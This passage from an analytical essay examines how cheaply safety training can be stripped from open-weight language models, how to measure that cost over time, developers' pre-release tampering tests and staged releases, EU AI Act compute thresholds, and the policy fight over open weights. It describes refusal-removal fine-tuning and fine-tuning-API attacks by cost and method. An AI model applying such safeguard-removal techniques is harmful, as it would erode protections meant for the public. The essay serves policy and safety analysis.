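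The target has to stay the same as well. For ordinary safety training, the testers could require refusals to fall below 5% on a private set of requests, with at least 90% of the MMLU-Pro score intact, as TamperBench does. They could require the filtered model to match its twin on factual questions it hadn't seen in training. They would also need a fixed limit on attempts, say forty per model, and would have to include the failed ones in the cost. Otherwise, a team that gets better at guessing the right settings would appear to have discovered a cheaper method.

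For each run, the testers should record FLOP, processor time, peak memory and cost in dollars. To measure how much a new method contributed, they would rerun the old method on the same processor and take the ratio between the two runs. To measure how much the hardware contributed, they would run one method on both an old and a new processor.

Dollar figures also need a consistent source of prices. In late 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for renting four kinds of Nvidia processor in the United States, both on demand and on terms that let the provider interrupt the job. Coverage starts with the H100, so A100 prices would have to come from another source.

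How many years this takes depends on how noisy the measurements are. Suppose each one is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. With one model, three yearly measurements would be enough to distinguish g = 4.2 from no change, but detecting g = 1.4 would take six. With four models whose errors are independent, four yearly measurements would be enough to detect g = 1.4.

Forty attempts on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would cost about $60 in computing, and forty training runs on K3 would cost about $520, plus loading and testing. Most of the expense would be skilled staff, who could publish the costs without publishing the methods.

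Part of the series could cover past years, because the weights of Llama 2-Chat and the methods researchers used on it in 2023 are still available. A team could run those methods and today's best ones on that model, with the same target and processor. Hindsight about which settings work would help the old methods a little, so the comparison would slightly understate the progress since 2023. It would still give the first measured rate for a fixed model, in weeks rather than years.

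## What the cost means for releasing and regulating open models

Removing the refusals from a small open-weight model costs cents, and the computing for the largest models probably costs hundreds of dollars. Many researchers conclude that developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights should ask what the model can do without its safeguards.

A downloaded model is protected only by what is in its weights. Removing that protection is cheap, so somebody will do it, and they can then share the altered model with everyone else. Publishing the weights therefore amounts to publishing the model without its safeguards, and developers should judge a release on that basis.

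This argument depends on removal being cheap, whether or not the price is still falling. A drop from $2 to 20 cents doesn't change the decision. A falling price matters only for safeguards that start out expensive to remove.

### How well the steps hold up

Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after a model's weights are released, which is mostly right. Developers can also publish a separate filter alongside the model. Anyone can switch it off, but they think such filters still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

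Whether removing a safeguard is cheap depends on which one it is. Refusals have been cheap to remove in the published tests, including those on TamperBench's 21 models. It is less clear that an attacker can cheaply teach a model a subject that the developer kept out of its training data. A model "without its safeguards" can therefore be one that no longer refuses, or one that someone has also trained to be as dangerous as possible.

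Tse and colleagues choose the stricter meaning. They divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who run whatever they can download to actors with roughly the resources of an AI developer. They want developers to assess what the best-resourced group could get out of the weights. This makes sense if that group is itself the danger, or if it would share its work. But a government that had trained a model for its own weapons programme might have good reasons to keep it secret, so ordinary users wouldn't necessarily benefit.

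Sharing clearly happens, though the largest altered models still need expensive machines to run.

The effect of removing safeguards also varies. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing them increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. In the British and American government tests of Kimi K3, however, the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting a simulated network attack, so for that task the released model was already about as dangerous as an altered one.

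The last step is the hardest to establish. A model without safety training does little extra harm if people can already get the same information from other tools. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### What developers test before release

The best-known attempt to measure how dangerous a model could be made is OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which the company published in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The biology version could browse the web, and the cybersecurity version could write and run code. They then compared both versions with other open models and with closed models.

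The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. gpt-oss might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

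A test like this gives only a lower bound on what anyone could extract from the model. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so for 2025 the bound may be fairly close to the true maximum. It is less reassuring about later years, when the weights will still be public and attackers may have better methods. Casper and colleagues report that the larger gpt-oss model was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the test.

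Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported tampering tests, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done this work without describing it.

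The survey predates Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test on Inkling and a smaller version. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities. One of the outside testers, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage.

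Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for instance because the model handles images and sound and is easy to customise. Ease of use matters because two models with the same test score can differ in how much skill it takes to misuse them.

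### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines Lab also argues for staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step as the evidence allows. Early stages could include a monitored service, fine-tuning on the developer's servers, and access for vetted defenders. The developer can watch how people use the model, and defenders get time to prepare. The lab adds that the stages have to move fast enough for the developer's lessons to stay relevant.

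Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened access more widely, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this release as an example, so the framework isn't an independent assessment of it.

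Releasing a model in stages doesn't change the cost of removing its safety training once the weights are public, but it does give the developer a chance to stop before the last stage. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate stage in which users could run part of the model themselves while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. They say nobody understands well how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down.

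The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 combines these practices. They call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step for open-weight release and sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions of the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. An open model should also count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who alters it.

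They leave the boundaries between the zones to an overall judgement. They say the remaining risk depends largely on how well safety training survives further training, but they set no minimum cost for removing the safety training. Two developers could therefore test the same model, get the same results and put it in different zones.

### Why compute thresholds miss small modifications

Regulators could also try to control the people who alter models. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model also becomes a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

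Take a model with 70 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6N formula for full training,

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

so the line is at 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary fine-tune on 5 million tokens with a low-rank adapter, which takes about 4N per token, uses

4 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tune uses 1.5 million times less compute than the threshold. On A100s at 40% of peak speed and $2 per GPU-hour, the fine-tune costs about $6, and reaching the threshold would cost about $9 million.

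When a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took, a substitute threshold applies, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that the Commission had earlier consulted on a much lower threshold of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

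| Line | FLOP | Multiple of the 5-million-token fine-tune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third of the original training, 70-billion-parameter model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,500,000 |
| Substitute line, systemic-risk models | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,400,000 |
| Substitute line, other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² | 24,000 |
| Line in the 2025 consultation draft | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications need almost no computation. But the Commission set the threshold high so that most people who fine-tune models wouldn't take on a provider's duties.

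A lower computation threshold wouldn't work either, because the amount of computation doesn't distinguish harmful modifications from harmless ones. Volkov's removal run used less computation than the customer-support job on a model of the same size, so any threshold low enough to cover the removal would also cover the customer-support job.

According to CMS, the one-third rule is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator might therefore argue that removing refusals changes the systemic risk, however little computation it took. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But even if this argument succeeded, a modifier's main duty would be to document the changes and the new training data, which someone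 who uploads an altered model anonymously is unlikely to do.

The Act regulates the original developer more strictly. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must then carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, even if the model is open-source. If that testing includes fine-tuning, it would resemble OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example falls below the threshold, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

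### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, and by 3 August there were more than 270. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign. Many signatories sell chips, computing or services used with open models. Anthropic, the best-known company not to sign, sells access to closed models but denies that it is protecting its business.

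In the letter, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main reply is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case that supports them. When Hugging Face investigated a breach of its own systems, closed models refused to help, so it used open ones. But a closed developer could also fix that problem by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less.

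The companies also argue that closed models aren't safe by default. Gomes supports this with a study by Qi and colleagues, in which removing safety training through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20. Closed models that users can fine-tune do share this weakness, and testing only open models for it would be inconsistent. But a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training examples, close an account or withdraw the service.

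Gomes argues more broadly that restricting open weights would push people towards unmonitored channels. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but neither involves a restriction on weights, so we can't infer from them how many misusers would find a substitute.

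As an alternative, Gomes proposes controls built into the processors, such as logs of training runs and limits on unverified computing. These have the same difficulty as the European thresholds, because a limit would have to be very low to catch the removal of refusals from a small model. It would also have to cover the many older chips that lack such controls.

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab judged their releases by how much risk they added. That test is sensible for a single release, but it can let risk build up over many. If each new open model is allowed to beat the best existing one by 5% on some dangerous task, then ten releases later the best open model could be 63% better than the first, though no single release added much. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative change. The result also depends on which models a release is compared with, since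 gpt-oss was behind a leading closed model but possibly slightly ahead of other open ones in biology.

The two sides are closer than the argument over a ban suggests. Anthropic published a reply to the letter in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company doesn't want a ban on open weights. He wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The signatories also support evaluation and adversarial testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The developer of a closed model can wait for evidence of harm and then change the model, but once open weights are released, nobody can withdraw the copies.

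Even if a model's safeguards are cheap to remove, anyone who wants to hold the model back would still have to show that, without them, it helps a misuser substantially more than existing tools do. They would also have to show that holding it back would make a difference, which is doubtful if another developer, perhaps in another country, is about to release an equally capable model.

Those who want to release such a model would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers from having the weights, and that a monitored service wouldn't give defenders most of the same benefit. The answer may differ by field. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it. Amodei worries that in biology a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing a defence would take years. A developer who relies on gaps in a model's knowledge to keep it safe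 should also publish what it cost to restore the missing knowledge in the strongest attack so far.
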